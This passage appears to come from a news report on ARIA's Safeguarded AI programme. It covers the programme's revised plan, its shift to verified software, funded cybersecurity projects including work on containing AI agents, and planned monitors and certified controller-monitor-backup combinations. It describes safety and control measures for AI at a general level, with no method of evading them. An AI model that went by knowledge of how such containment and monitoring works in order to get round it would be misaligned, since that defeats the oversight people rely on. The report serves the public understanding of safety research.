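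Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, attributes the changes to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. It does not list the difficulty of building world models as a reason. Still, the new focus on software postpones the hardest modelling problems, because software has a much better-defined interface with its surroundings than a robot or a power grid does. The focus also has a precedent in an earlier American programme, in which verified software such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

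ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as its next deadline.

The toolkit is still meant to handle physical systems. The revised plan calls for a modelling language that covers continuous states and both probabilistic and non-probabilistic uncertainty. It also calls for monitors that compare new observations with the model of the environment, and for certified combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

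The existing physical projects will continue to their scheduled ends. One of the teams, SAILS, has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with companies to test its tools. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
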